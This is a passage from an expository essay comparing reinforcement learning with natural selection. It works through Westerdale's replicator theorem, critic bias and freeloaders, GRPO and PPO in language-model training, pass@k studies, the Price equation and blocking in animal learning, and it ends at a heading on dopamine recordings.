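The strongest argument that all this is still selection comes from Tom Westerdale's manuscript *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference* (2024). Westerdale set out to prove a claim by the computer scientist John Holland, whose 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* treated learning and evolution as similar processes. In a one-page chronology, *Research 1969* (2024), Westerdale recalls first hearing the idea from Holland in about 1962. Learners that credit an action with the payoffs that actually follow it fit the idea fairly easily, but TD learners were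 harder to fit.

The selection analogy runs into a difficulty even without TD errors. Learning changes conditional probabilities, such as the probability of action 1 given that the agent is in room A, while evolution changes unconditional frequencies, such as the share of a population that carries a gene. How often the agent takes action 1 in room A also depends on how often it reaches room A, which learning changes too. For years Westerdale could not find a usable formula for the combined effect.

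The solution, which came in 2014, was to count payoffs before an action as well as after it. Westerdale's agent moves through a finite set of states without ever stopping, and each state has a fixed payoff. The excess payoff of a state is its payoff minus the agent's average payoff per step. Three definitions follow:

- The post-value of a state is the expected total excess payoff on and after a visit to it. This is an undiscounted value function, measured relative to the average.
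- The pre-value of a state is the expected total excess payoff on and before a visit to it.
- The total value of a step from state i to state j is the pre-value of i plus the post-value of j. For a longer string of steps, one also adds the excess payoffs of the states in between.

Pre-value plays no part in learning, because all the actions available in a state have the same past. It matters only for working out how learning changes the frequency of each action. If an action tends to come after large payoffs, it will become more common as the agent learns to collect them, even if the action itself produces no payoff.

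Let φ be the frequency of a string of steps, υ its total value and K the learning rate. Westerdale's theorem is that

dφ/dt = Kφυ

for every string of any length, if and only if the learner changes the probability of each step at K times its present probability times its advantage. (Westerdale calls the advantage the "choice value" and writes it h.) In other words, if each state follows the replicator equation at the same speed, then so do all strings of actions. Strings of genes in an evolving population follow the same formula, apart from complications such as sexual recombination, which breaks up the longer ones. The proof is in a companion manuscript, Westerdale's *Learning Resembles Evolution* (2024).

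### Whole trips through the maze

The maze makes the theorem easy to check. Let each trip lead straight back to the start, and treat a trip as a string of two actions. Its total value is then its payoff minus 2.25, the average payoff of a trip under the 50–50 policy. With K = 1, the theorem gives these rates:

| Trip | Share of trips | Payoff | Total value | Rate of change of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
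| Left, action 1 | 0.25 | 4 | +1.75 | +0.4375 |
| Left, action 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −2.25 | −0.5625 |
| Right, action 1 | 0.25 | 3 | +0.75 | +0.1875 |
| Right, action 2 | 0.25 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

The separate rates for each state give the same answers. The probability of Left falls at 0.125 while the probability of action 1 in room A rises at 1. The share of trips with both therefore rises at −0.125 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4375.

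This works because proportional growth rates add up along a trip. The rate for Left is V(A) − V(start) = −0.25, and the rate for action 1 is 4 − V(A) = 2. V(A) cancels in the sum, which leaves 4 − V(start) = 1.75. The driver's intermediate predictions cancelled in the same way when the TD errors added up to 13.

So with an exact critic, a learner that only compares actions within one state changes the shares of whole trips as if it had compared whole trips. The total value of Left, −0.25, is the average of the total values of the two trips that include it, just as the value of a gene is an average over the organisms that carry it. This supports the analogy, because giving credit one step at a time then has the same effect as selection among complete outcomes.

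Westerdale also extends to many states the earlier single-state result, that average fitness rises at a rate equal to its variance. The extension is an analogue of the biologist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Write m for the average payoff, F for the frequency of each step and h for its advantage. Then

dm/dt = K Σ Fh²

Average payoff therefore rises until no available action has an advantage over any other in its state. In the maze, the doors contribute 0.0625 per trip, room A 2 and room B 0.125, for a total of 2.1875, which is also the variance of the payoffs in the table. The earlier finding that TD learning does not climb any score applies to the critic's updates, whereas an actor with an exact critic does climb average payoff.

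### What a biased critic does

Few critics are exact. An agent in a large world can't keep a separate estimate for every state, so it has to lump states together, and its estimates stay wrong even after they have stopped changing. Westerdale's method is to ask what the payoffs would have to be for those estimates to be right. If w(i) is the critic's estimate for state i and P(i,j) is the probability of going from i to j, the "false payoff" of state i is

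w(i) − Σ_j P(i,j)w(j)

The theorem holds for any payoffs, so it holds for these. Strings of actions therefore grow or shrink according to a false total value, which one computes from the false payoffs. The population of strings still evolves, but as if the world paid what the critic's estimates imply. The real average payoff now changes at the rate

dm/dt = K Σ Fhĥ

where h is the real advantage of a step and ĥ is its false advantage. A step counts against the sum if one is positive and the other negative. If enough steps do, average payoff falls.

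The claim in this argument that strings evolve as if the payoffs were the false ones can't show that learning tracks reward. Some set of false payoffs will fit any set of estimates, even random numbers, so the claim would be true however bad the critic was.

Once a TD critic that works from features, such as "there is a lever here", has settled, the average payoff associated with each feature is the same whether one uses the true payoffs or the false ones. In the simplest case, each feature is a group of states with one shared estimate. For this case, Westerdale's short summary *Latest News* (2024) describes the error as a transfer of payoff between states within each group, which credits the wrong states but doesn't create any payoff.

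Holland's bucket brigade is the easiest place to watch these transfers. It assigns credit in a system of rules of the form "in this situation, do that". In such systems, as Smith (2008), in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, describes, a genetic algorithm shapes the pool of rules over the long run. Each rule has a cash balance. In Westerdale's simplified version, a rule that fires adds a fraction ε of the payoff that follows to its balance, and passes the same fraction of its balance to the rule that fired just before it. If rule x fires and then rule y, the balance of x changes by

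ε × (payoff + balance of y − balance of x)

This is TD(0) without discounting, with one estimate for each rule. If a rule applies in several situations, its balance is an average over all of them.

### A freeloader

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a room with a lever that gives a reward of 4. The right door leads past a reward of 1 to a room with an identical lever that gives nothing. The agent has three rules: go left, go right, and press the lever. The lever rule fires in both rooms but has only one balance for both.

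If the agent chooses each door half the time, the lever rule's balance settles at 2. On a Left trip, the rule takes in 4ε and passes 2ε back to Left. On a Right trip, it takes in nothing and still passes 2ε back to Right. Left trips pay into the balance and Right trips draw on it. (If each trip runs straight into the next, as in Westerdale's setting, this shifts the balances of both doors by the same amount and changes nothing below.)

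| Trip | True payoff | Payoff the critic implies | True advantage of the door | False advantage of the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then lever | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, then lever | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | | |

The critic has moved 2 units of payoff from the lever that produced them to the lever that didn't. The average is unchanged, as the conservation result requires. But Right's estimated payoff is now higher than Left's, so the probability of choosing Right grows at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With K = 1, average payoff per trip changes at 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1.5) × 0.5 = −0.75. With an exact critic, it would have risen at 2.25.

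Westerdale calls a string like "Right, then lever" a freeloader, because it spreads on credit for payoffs that other strings earned.

The error doesn't correct itself. As the agent goes Left less often, the lever rule's balance falls, which lowers the critic's estimates for both doors equally, so Right stays ahead by the value of the crumb. By the time the agent goes Left on one trip in ten, the balance is 0.4, the critic's estimates are 0.4 for Left and 1.4 for Right, and the average reward has fallen to 1.3. Eventually the agent always goes Right and gets 1 per trip instead of the 4 it could get by going Left. The critic's estimates can be fully up to date throughout, and the lever rule's balance is the correct average reward for pressing a lever.

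Here one-step TD learning comes to prefer the worse door, whereas in the earlier case of rooms that look alike it only failed to tell which door was better. REINFORCE would not make this mistake with the same three rules, because it would credit Left with 4 and Right with 1. Separate estimates for the two levers would also solve the problem.

Westerdale thinks freeloaders occur, with few exceptions, wherever a TD critic assigns the scores, and that the known remedies reduce them but don't eliminate them. Westerdale still considers TD methods worth using, because learning would be extremely slow without the noise reduction they provide. The manuscript contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how much freeloaders reduce payoff in practice. They may matter little in a large network that can distinguish most situations.

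### The conditions on the theorem

Both of Westerdale's manuscripts are unpublished. The central proof is elementary, and the figures for the maze agree with it, but some of the convergence results used for TD critics are in other unpublished manuscripts. The argument also needs several conditions that ordinary actor-critic learners often don't meet.

The critic's estimates must have converged for the current policy, and must converge again as the policy changes. Westerdale expects this to happen if the actor learns slowly enough, but reports a proof only for the bucket brigade when the agent can tell all states apart. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Konda and Tsitsiklis used a similar difference in learning speeds in 2000 for the first convergence proof for actor-critic methods with function approximation. The theorem doesn't cover Baird's example because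 the critic's estimates never converge there.

The actor and the critic must also use the same features. Otherwise the critic may assign different values to two situations that the actor can't distinguish, and the actor then can't make the change indicated by the critic's estimates. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) identifies two cases without this mismatch, one in which the actor has a separate preference for every action in every state and one in which the actor and the critic use matching linear features. Westerdale points out that the actor and critic in Sutton and Barto's textbook use different features.

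The agent must learn at the same speed in every state, however often it visits them. The four-operation step above breaks this condition because it changes preferences only in the state the agent has just left. A plain policy gradient also slows learning about rare actions. Barzdukas and colleagues call the result a "warped" replicator equation. In their analysis, the best policies still take over, but the ratio between two equally good policies no longer stays constant.

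Finally, the environment must be deterministic. Suppose going Left leads to a coin toss, where heads gives a payoff of 4 and tails gives 0. "Left, heads" has a much higher total value than "Left, tails", but the two strings always become more or less likely together, because learning can't change the coin. The formula therefore fails for strings that include chance events. Westerdale suggests repairing it with another set of false payoffs, under which changing the environment's probabilities would bring no gain, but doesn't work this out.

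The exact formula depends on these conditions more than the main conclusion does. Even a rough version of the theorem would show that an actor-critic learner keeps much of the form of selection: it tries actions, and those with higher scores take over from those with lower scores. Like TD learning in general, it lacks the second mark of pure selection, because the score is an estimate inside the learner. So in these methods, training selects for behaviour that the critic rates highly, rather than for whatever behaviour earned reward. The lever example shows that the behaviour selected can be the one that earns less.

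### Whether biology has anything comparable

Westerdale would answer, correctly, that biology has freeloaders too. A microbe that uses an enzyme its neighbours produce, without making any itself, can spread through a population and leave every member worse off. A fall in average payoff therefore does not by itself disqualify a process as selection.

But the microbe does benefit from the food. It absorbs the food and divides more often, and those extra divisions are how it spreads. The Right trip in the lever example gets only credit from the left-hand lever. It earns 1 every time, and it spreads because the learner's records overstate what it earns. No such records affect a gene's spread. Biologists do calculate reproductive value, an individual's expected contribution to future generations, but an error in the calculation would not change which genes spread.

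Mate choice is a better candidate. A peahen that prefers showy tails is in effect estimating a male's quality from his tail, and the estimate can be wrong. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) groups such signals with dopamine and performance metrics as examples of "proxy failure". The peahen's preference affects which males reproduce, but even a male she overrates spreads his genes through actual chicks. For the genes behind his tail, her preference is part of the environment, like the climate or the local predators.

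The closest match to a critic is in animals that learn. In Barto's account, evolution supplies the fixed critic and experience trains the adaptive one. An animal with a poor critic may learn a habit that gets it less food, just as the agent learned to go Right. But natural selection depends on how many offspring the animal actually leaves, so a tendency to form bad estimates can be selected against. The agent at the two doors has no such outer check unless its designers compare the payoff it actually collects with that of other agents.

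## From sampled trials to gradients through the critic

In the lever example, a wrong critic made the agent choose the worse door more often, but the agent had tried both doors. Some training methods give the critic more influence by using its estimates to move the policy toward actions the agent has never tried. Current methods range from ones that only reweight answers a model has produced to ones that use a learned model of the world to work out a better action, which the agent then performs for the first time.

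### Four answers and no critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common method for training language models to reason. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The model writes a group of answers to one question, a checker gives each answer a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If answer i earns rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, every token in that answer gets the advantage

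Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones. If a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update makes the tokens in that detour more likely too.

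Dividing by σ gives extra weight to rare successes. If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73, and the others would have had −0.58 each. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the lone success would have an advantage of 0.75.

The group's average here corresponds to average fitness in the replicator equation. GRPO has the first three marks of pure selection about as clearly as REINFORCE does: the model actually writes the answers, each answer receives its own reward, and the answers' probabilities change according to their rewards. Like natural selection, GRPO also needs differences among the variants. When all four answers to a question are correct, or all four are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, therefore drops such questions, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes.

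Because the model uses the same weights for all its answers, strengthening one answer also strengthens similar answers that it didn't write this time. Similarly, when breeders select for one trait, a genetically linked trait changes too.

### A critic as a baseline

PPO replaces the group with a critic that estimates, at each token, the reward the answer will earn. It builds each token's advantage from the TD errors that follow:

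Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the TD errors add up, as the driver's did, to the final reward minus the critic's present estimate, so the critic only supplies a baseline. With λ = 0, the advantage is just the next TD error.

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and earns a reward of 1:

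| Step | Critic's estimate before the step | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the problem up badly | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Notices the mistake and fixes it | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Finishes the calculation | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With λ = 1, all three steps gain probability because the answer was correct. A critic with poor estimates then adds noise but, as before, its estimate for the present state does not favour any action on average. With λ = 0, the bad set-up loses probability even though the answer earned full reward. That is probably the right result, but it depends on the critic's estimate falling from 0.5 to 0.3, which reflects what happened in other answers. Lowering λ therefore weakens the second mark of pure selection, that each variant's score comes from its own consequences.

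In a long answer, a fixed λ below 1 leaves the final reward with almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens. Some recent recipes therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(bL) for an answer of L tokens, where b is a constant. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, calculate that the final reward's weight at the first token of a long answer is about 0.51 when b is 1.5, 0.14 when b is 0.5, and 0.000045 when b is 0.1. In the last case, the critic determines almost all of an early token's advantage.

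PPO also limits how far one update can go. It stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of the new probability to the old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then rise to 0.6 before the limit applies, but one with a probability of 0.001 can only rise to 0.0012. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) instead uses DPPO, which limits the absolute change in probability. DAPO keeps the ratio but raises its upper limit, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further.

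### Following the critic's slope

GRPO and PPO use a number for how good a sampled action was, but they don't use the slope, which is how the outcome would change if the action changed slightly. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of gradient estimator. Score-function estimators use only the outcome's score, so they work even if actions are discrete and the environment's dynamics are unknown. Pathwise estimators use the slope, which usually makes them less noisy, but they require the outcome to vary smoothly with the action.

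A critic can supply that smooth path when an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force applied at a robot's joint. The deterministic policy gradient, which David Silver and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses a policy without randomness, a = μ(s), with weights θ. It changes the weights in proportion to

∇_θ μ(s) × ∇_a Q̂(s,a), taken at a = μ(s)

The second factor is the critic's slope, which gives the direction in which to change the action. The first factor converts that direction into a change in the weights.

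Suppose the critic's estimate in some state is Q̂(a) = −(a − 3)², and the policy currently chooses a = 1. The slope there is −2(1 − 3) = +4. With a step size of 0.1, the action moves to 1.4, then to 1.72, and on toward 3. The policy takes the first step without trying any other action near 1.

A selection process has to find the direction by trial. It might try 0.8 and 1.2, receive −4.84 and −3.24, and keep 1.2. In steps of 0.2, it reaches 3 after ten rounds, or twenty trials. The number of trials grows with the number of quantities to adjust. A robot with twenty joints would need forty trials to test a higher and a lower force at every joint, whereas differentiating the critic gives all twenty slopes at once.

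Both methods give the same direction here. The two trials differ by 1.6 in payoff and by 0.4 in action, which again gives a slope of 4. Asadulaev and colleagues use a more general result from Fairbank and Alonso (2012). Under some smoothness conditions, if a policy adds random noise to a chosen action, the score-function update and the slope update are equal on average. A defender of the selection analogy could therefore call the slope method selection with the noise removed, and add that the critic learned its slope from earlier trials, since a critic trained only on a = 1 would have no basis for estimating the payoff at 1.2. Agents that use the slope method do add noise to their actions so that the critic can learn.

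This defence is fairly convincing when the critic fills gaps between actions the agent has tried, but less so when it extrapolates. Suppose the agent has tried actions 0, 1 and 2 and received rewards of −9, −4 and −1. The only quadratic through these points is −(a − 3)², so a critic that fits a quadratic leads the actor to choose 3. Selection among the tried actions would have kept 2. The agent had never tried 3, but the critic's score for it determined what the agent did next. This violates the fourth mark of pure selection, that the score does not guide new variation. REINFORCE and GRPO at least roughly satisfy it.

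Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018, does the same with a random policy. The actor maximizes the average of

Q̂(s,a) − τ ln π(a|s)

The second term rewards variety, and τ sets how much. The best policy in the example is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance τ/2, so the agent keeps trying actions on both sides of the peak. To train the actor, the method draws new actions for states from stored experience and follows the critic's slope at those actions. The agent never performs these actions in those states, so they are trials only in the sense that the critic evaluates them.

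### How actors exploit critic errors

Suppose the quadratic is right up to a = 2, but any action above 2.5 drives the robot's arm into a table. A critic fitted to the trials at 0, 1 and 2 still moves the actor to 3. If the agent then performs that action, the critic learns from the bad payoff of the collision, and the actor moves back. An agent that learns only from stored data never gets this correction.

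Critic errors also affect actors without any extrapolation, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest of the three estimates is +1 in seven cases out of eight and averages 0.75. The critic therefore overestimates the chosen action on average, even though its estimate for each action is unbiased. If the critic bootstraps from that estimate, the error spreads to earlier states. Researchers say that the actor "exploits" the critic, although this requires no intention.

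TD3, which Scott Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the training targets. In the example with three actions, scoring each action by the lower of two independent estimates cuts the average overestimate from 0.75 to about 0.16. The improvement is smaller with real critics, because they learn from the same experience and so share some errors. TD3 also adds noise to the actions in its targets, which averages out narrow peaks in the estimates, and updates the actor less often than the critics. Methods for learning from stored data often go further. Some keep the policy close to the actions in the data, and others lower the estimates for actions missing from it. Both approaches partly restore a limit of selection, which can act only on variants that have been tried.

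### Gradients through a learned world

An agent can also differentiate through a model of its environment. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns to predict the next state and the reward, then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. The original version follows the slope of the predicted return back through the whole chain of predictions. Asadulaev and colleagues give the rule for such a chain. In words, the slope of the return at one state is

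effect of the state on the present reward + γ × effect of the state on the next state × slope at the next state

Averaged over chance events, this is the slope of the value function.

In a simple example, a push of strength a moves a cart to position x = a, the learned model predicts that it will then roll to y = 2x, and the reward is −(y − 6)². With a = 1, the predicted reward is −16. The reward's slope is 8 with respect to y, and therefore 16 with respect to both x and a, so the actor pushes harder until a reaches 3. If the real cart stays at x, the best push is 6, and a push of 3 earns −9 instead of 0. Such model errors can multiply over a long chain of predictions.

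Later versions of Dreamer have also used the REINFORCE update on imagined sequences. That still replaces real trials with predicted ones, but it compares sampled outcomes instead of following a slope. In both cases the agent keeps acting in the real environment, which supplies new data for correcting the model. (Using a model to choose an action just before taking it is planning, which a later section covers.)

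Asadulaev and colleagues argue that even GRPO partly works this way. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, draws directly on earlier tokens when it processes each token. The gradient computed in training therefore carries credit back from later tokens to earlier ones, by a rule of the same form as the one above. The random choice of each token blocks part of this credit, and their bound on the missing part shrinks as the model's choices become more predictable.

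The argument shows that GRPO can spread credit through a network in a structured way without a critic. But in the formula, the advantage of a sampled answer multiplies every term of this backward signal. After four wrong answers, every advantage is zero, so the signal is zero, whereas a critic's slope could still lead toward a better action. GRPO therefore depends on differences between answers the model has tried.

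### The Price equation and directed change

Evolutionary theory has a very general equation for change, which could in principle settle whether following a slope counts as selection. George Price published it in 1970. For a population with some trait θ, the change in the average trait is

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1, and Δθ is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The covariance is positive when individuals with higher trait values leave more offspring. The other term covers changes that occur during transmission, such as mutations that tend to shift the trait in one direction.

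Suppose half a population has a trait value of 0.8 and a relative fitness of 0.5, and the other half has a trait value of 1.2 and a relative fitness of 1.5. The covariance between trait and fitness is 0.1. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the average trait value moves from 1 to 1.1, entirely through the covariance term. The actor that followed the critic's slope from 1 to 1.4 is different because there is only one variant. The covariance is therefore zero, so in the equation's terms the step involves no selection, and the whole change of 0.4 falls under transmission.

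Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, counts the same step differently. Frank rewrites the equation as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M rescales it, the bias b covers effects such as momentum from past updates, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f is the regression of fitness on them. In the example, the variance of 0.04 times the regression slope of 2.5 gives the same 0.1. When Frank shrinks the population to a single point, the regression slope becomes an ordinary gradient, and the algorithm's step size can replace the variance. The actor's move is now 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and all of it comes from the force term, which began as the covariance term.

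The same step is thus entirely transmission in one accounting and entirely force in the other, and both add up. This doesn't contradict Frank, who presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, and notes that the Price equation defines fitness "tautologically" from the frequencies before and after. Because the equation fits every possible change, even a programmer typing in 1.4 by hand, it can't be used to tell which changes are selection.

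Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, similarly argues that an explanation is circular if it calls whatever persisted "fit" only after seeing that it persisted. Modelers should specify the types, their fitnesses and the rules of transfer beforehand. One of Farzulla's examples has two types, and every transfer produces the first with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.99, regardless of the source's type. The second type ends up with 99% of the population even if the first is much fitter, because transmission alone determines the final shares.

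Frank's version does help with the narrower question of where the metric, M, comes from. In biology, the variation in the population sets it. If every individual has the trait value 1, M is zero and the population can't move, however steep the slope. The designer of a learning algorithm chooses M, so a single action can move even with no variants around it. The two processes therefore differ in how they get their direction, rather than in how we label the terms.

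### Critics in language-model training

Tokens are discrete, so a language model can't move slightly from one token toward a better one. The recipes below all train on sampled answers and differ mainly in whether a critic helps score them.

Early training from human feedback mostly used PPO with a critic. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well in 2025. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the practical reasons. A critic is usually about as large as the model it helps to train, so it roughly doubles the memory a run needs. If its predictions drift, they spoil the policy's updates without obvious signs. GRPO already samples several answers per question, so it can compute a baseline from them without a critic.

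Critics have since returned in several recipes, including VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero in 2025, partly because each attempt now takes more compute. An agent working in a software environment may take dozens of turns, and a group of sixteen attempts takes sixteen times as much compute as one. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SAO, which makes one attempt per task and updates its critic more often than its actor. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes large-scale pretraining of the critic as essential to SAO, because an untrained critic starts with badly calibrated estimates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that methods with a critic learn more from each sample than methods without one.

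Qi and colleagues studied why critics make training unstable. They used 1,460 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 100%. With standard PPO, the reward rose and then collapsed. DPPO prevented the collapse when λ was 1. At λ = 0.99, the policy's advantages also depend on the critic's later estimates, and training became unstable again. The critic was predicting values below 0 or above 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. Restricting its predictions to that range let the reward approach its maximum.

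They also found that one critic only appeared accurate. Its training targets contained its own earlier estimates, and it mostly learned to match those. It soon accounted for almost all the variance in the targets, while the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on final rewards instead made learning faster and steadier. On about 40,300 maths problems, the full recipe with one answer per question beat a group method with sixteen answers per question, using the same total number of answers. On other models, with up to 30 billion parameters, the recipe matched or beat the group method.

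Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update.

| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, 3-billion-parameter model | best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 or 16 answers) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 or 4,096 answers) |
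| Computer tasks in a terminal, 4-billion-parameter model | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 or 512 attempts) | all methods within 0.6 points (2,048 attempts) |

Their explanation is that larger batches remove noise but not bias. They measure how closely an update points along the true policy gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is on average about

c/√(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the cosine without noise. In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 100, the cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.29 for GRPO. With a batch of 10,000, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. Measurements on simulated control tasks fitted the formula well, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it directly on language models.

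The critic's benefit also depends on the number of attempts per update. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. Wei and colleagues trained each terminal setting only once, and their critics received information hidden from the policy, such as the tests used for grading, so critics without it may do worse. When PPO relied most on the critic, with b = 0.1, GRPO overtook it in six of seven settings as batches grew. When PPO gave the final reward more weight, it usually matched or beat GRPO. So a critic's estimates seem most useful when real outcomes are scarce, and relying on them heavily can hurt performance when outcomes are plentiful.

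### Whether training adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only reweights answers that a model already produces, it should make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A rise in pass@1 shows that correct answers have become more common. If the base model (the model before this training) solves as many problems as the trained model when k is large, training may have added little that the base model couldn't already do.

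In the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues with Alice and Bob, the improvement almost certainly came from amplifying a policy the model already had. Even after training, Gemma's accuracy on the rewarded questions was slightly below the 0.65 it had scored before the researchers built the two policies into it. In ordinary training, nobody builds the successful policy into the model beforehand.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with 4 billion parameters to a version trained with GRPO, using 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. In a separate run with up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model's lead had disappeared by k = 256, when it solved 61.40% of the problems and the base model solved 61.64%. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025. Training also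 reduced variety, as selection often does. Across sixteen answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model 3.2.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this happens. Ordinary training learns from sampled answers, so it has nothing to reinforce when no sample is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of sixteen attempts contain no correct answer. Training on easier problems can make the correct solution even rarer.

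Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement. They let the base model write, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%, and it is hard to describe that as a new ability. The later choices mattered more, and simple rules didn't reproduce them. For example, the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered its pass@1 to 4.48%.

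They also made the base model's likely answers even likelier without training it, and found no consistent gain on AIME. This isn't strong evidence against amplification, because reinforcement learning favours answers that earn reward, whether or not they were common before.

The mixed model, which took 4% of its tokens from the trained model, solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model did. So the trained model's choices were useful on problems that it often failed to solve itself, perhaps because its outputs had become less varied. The mixed model's lead over the base model was less certain, since the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

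The claim that an answer was "already there" in the base model can also be trivially true, because a softmax gives every possible answer some probability. Suppose a solution needs twenty independent choices, and the base model makes each correctly one time in ten. It would find the solution once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training on easier problems raises each choice to 90%, the model finds it about 12% of the time. Training only amplified choices the base model could already make, but the result is an ability that no one could in practice have sampled from that model. Evolution builds complex organs in a similar way, by accumulating changes that each spread separately. Pass@256 results don't establish whether large language models gain abilities like this, especially since these tests used small models and fairly short training.

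Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues the same for training that sorts problems by how often the model solves them and gives targeted guidance on those it almost never solves. If the guidance produces the first correct answers, then the new variants come from the guidance, and reinforcement only makes them common.

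## Reward prediction errors in animal brains

A critic lets a program learn from the gap between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. By the late 1960s psychologists had found signs that animals learn from the same gap, and neuroscientists later found brain cells whose activity closely resembles a TD error. Under the law of effect, by contrast, an outcome strengthens a response whether or not the animal expected it.

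### Blocking

In the basic experiment, a rat first learns that food follows a tone. A light then comes on together with the tone, and the same food follows. After many such trials the rat hardly responds to the light alone, although food has followed the light every time. A rat that was not first trained on the tone does learn about the light. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, which psychologists call blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that blocking ruled out the idea that closeness in time is enough for learning.

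*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) reports blocking in a task where rats had to act to get their reward, so the law of effect applies directly. Sugar water came only if a rat entered a delivery port during the cue. One group trained with a sound for 14 or 15 sessions, then with the same sound and a flashing light together for four days. A control group had the light together with a new sound instead. When the light later came on alone, the first group spent less time in the port than the controls. Both groups had received sugar water for entering the port during the light, so the law of effect would have tied that response to the light in both.

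The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 explains the difference. In simplified form, each cue present on a trial changes its strength V by

ΔV = α(r − ΣV)

where r is the reward and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. Suppose the reward is 1 and α is 0.2. If the sound already has a strength of 1, the bracket is zero and the light gains nothing. If the sound is new, the bracket is 1 and the light gains 0.2. Doubling the reward when the light first appears also makes the bracket 1, so the light should gain strength again. Experimenters do find this, and call it unblocking.

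Blocking alone doesn't prove that animals predict reward, because REINFORCE can produce it without a value function. Suppose the preference for entering the port is the sum of a weight for the sound and a weight for the light. Each rewarded entry then raises both weights by αG(1 − π), where π is the probability of entering. If the sound has already raised π to 0.98, the light's weight rises by 0.02αG, compared with 0.5αG in an animal that enters half the time. Doubling the reward would raise the light's increase only to 0.04αG, so unblocking is better evidence that animals predict reward.

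Blocking is also compatible with some kinds of selection. In the replicator equation, a type spreads only if its fitness is above average, so a type that already makes up the whole population gains nothing from being fit. But that average is taken over types reproducing at the same time, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model compares the reward with an expectation the animal formed on earlier trials with a different cue. The light's gain in associative strength therefore depends on more than what followed the light, so the second mark of pure selection is missing, as it is in TD learning.

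### Dopamine recordings in monkeys

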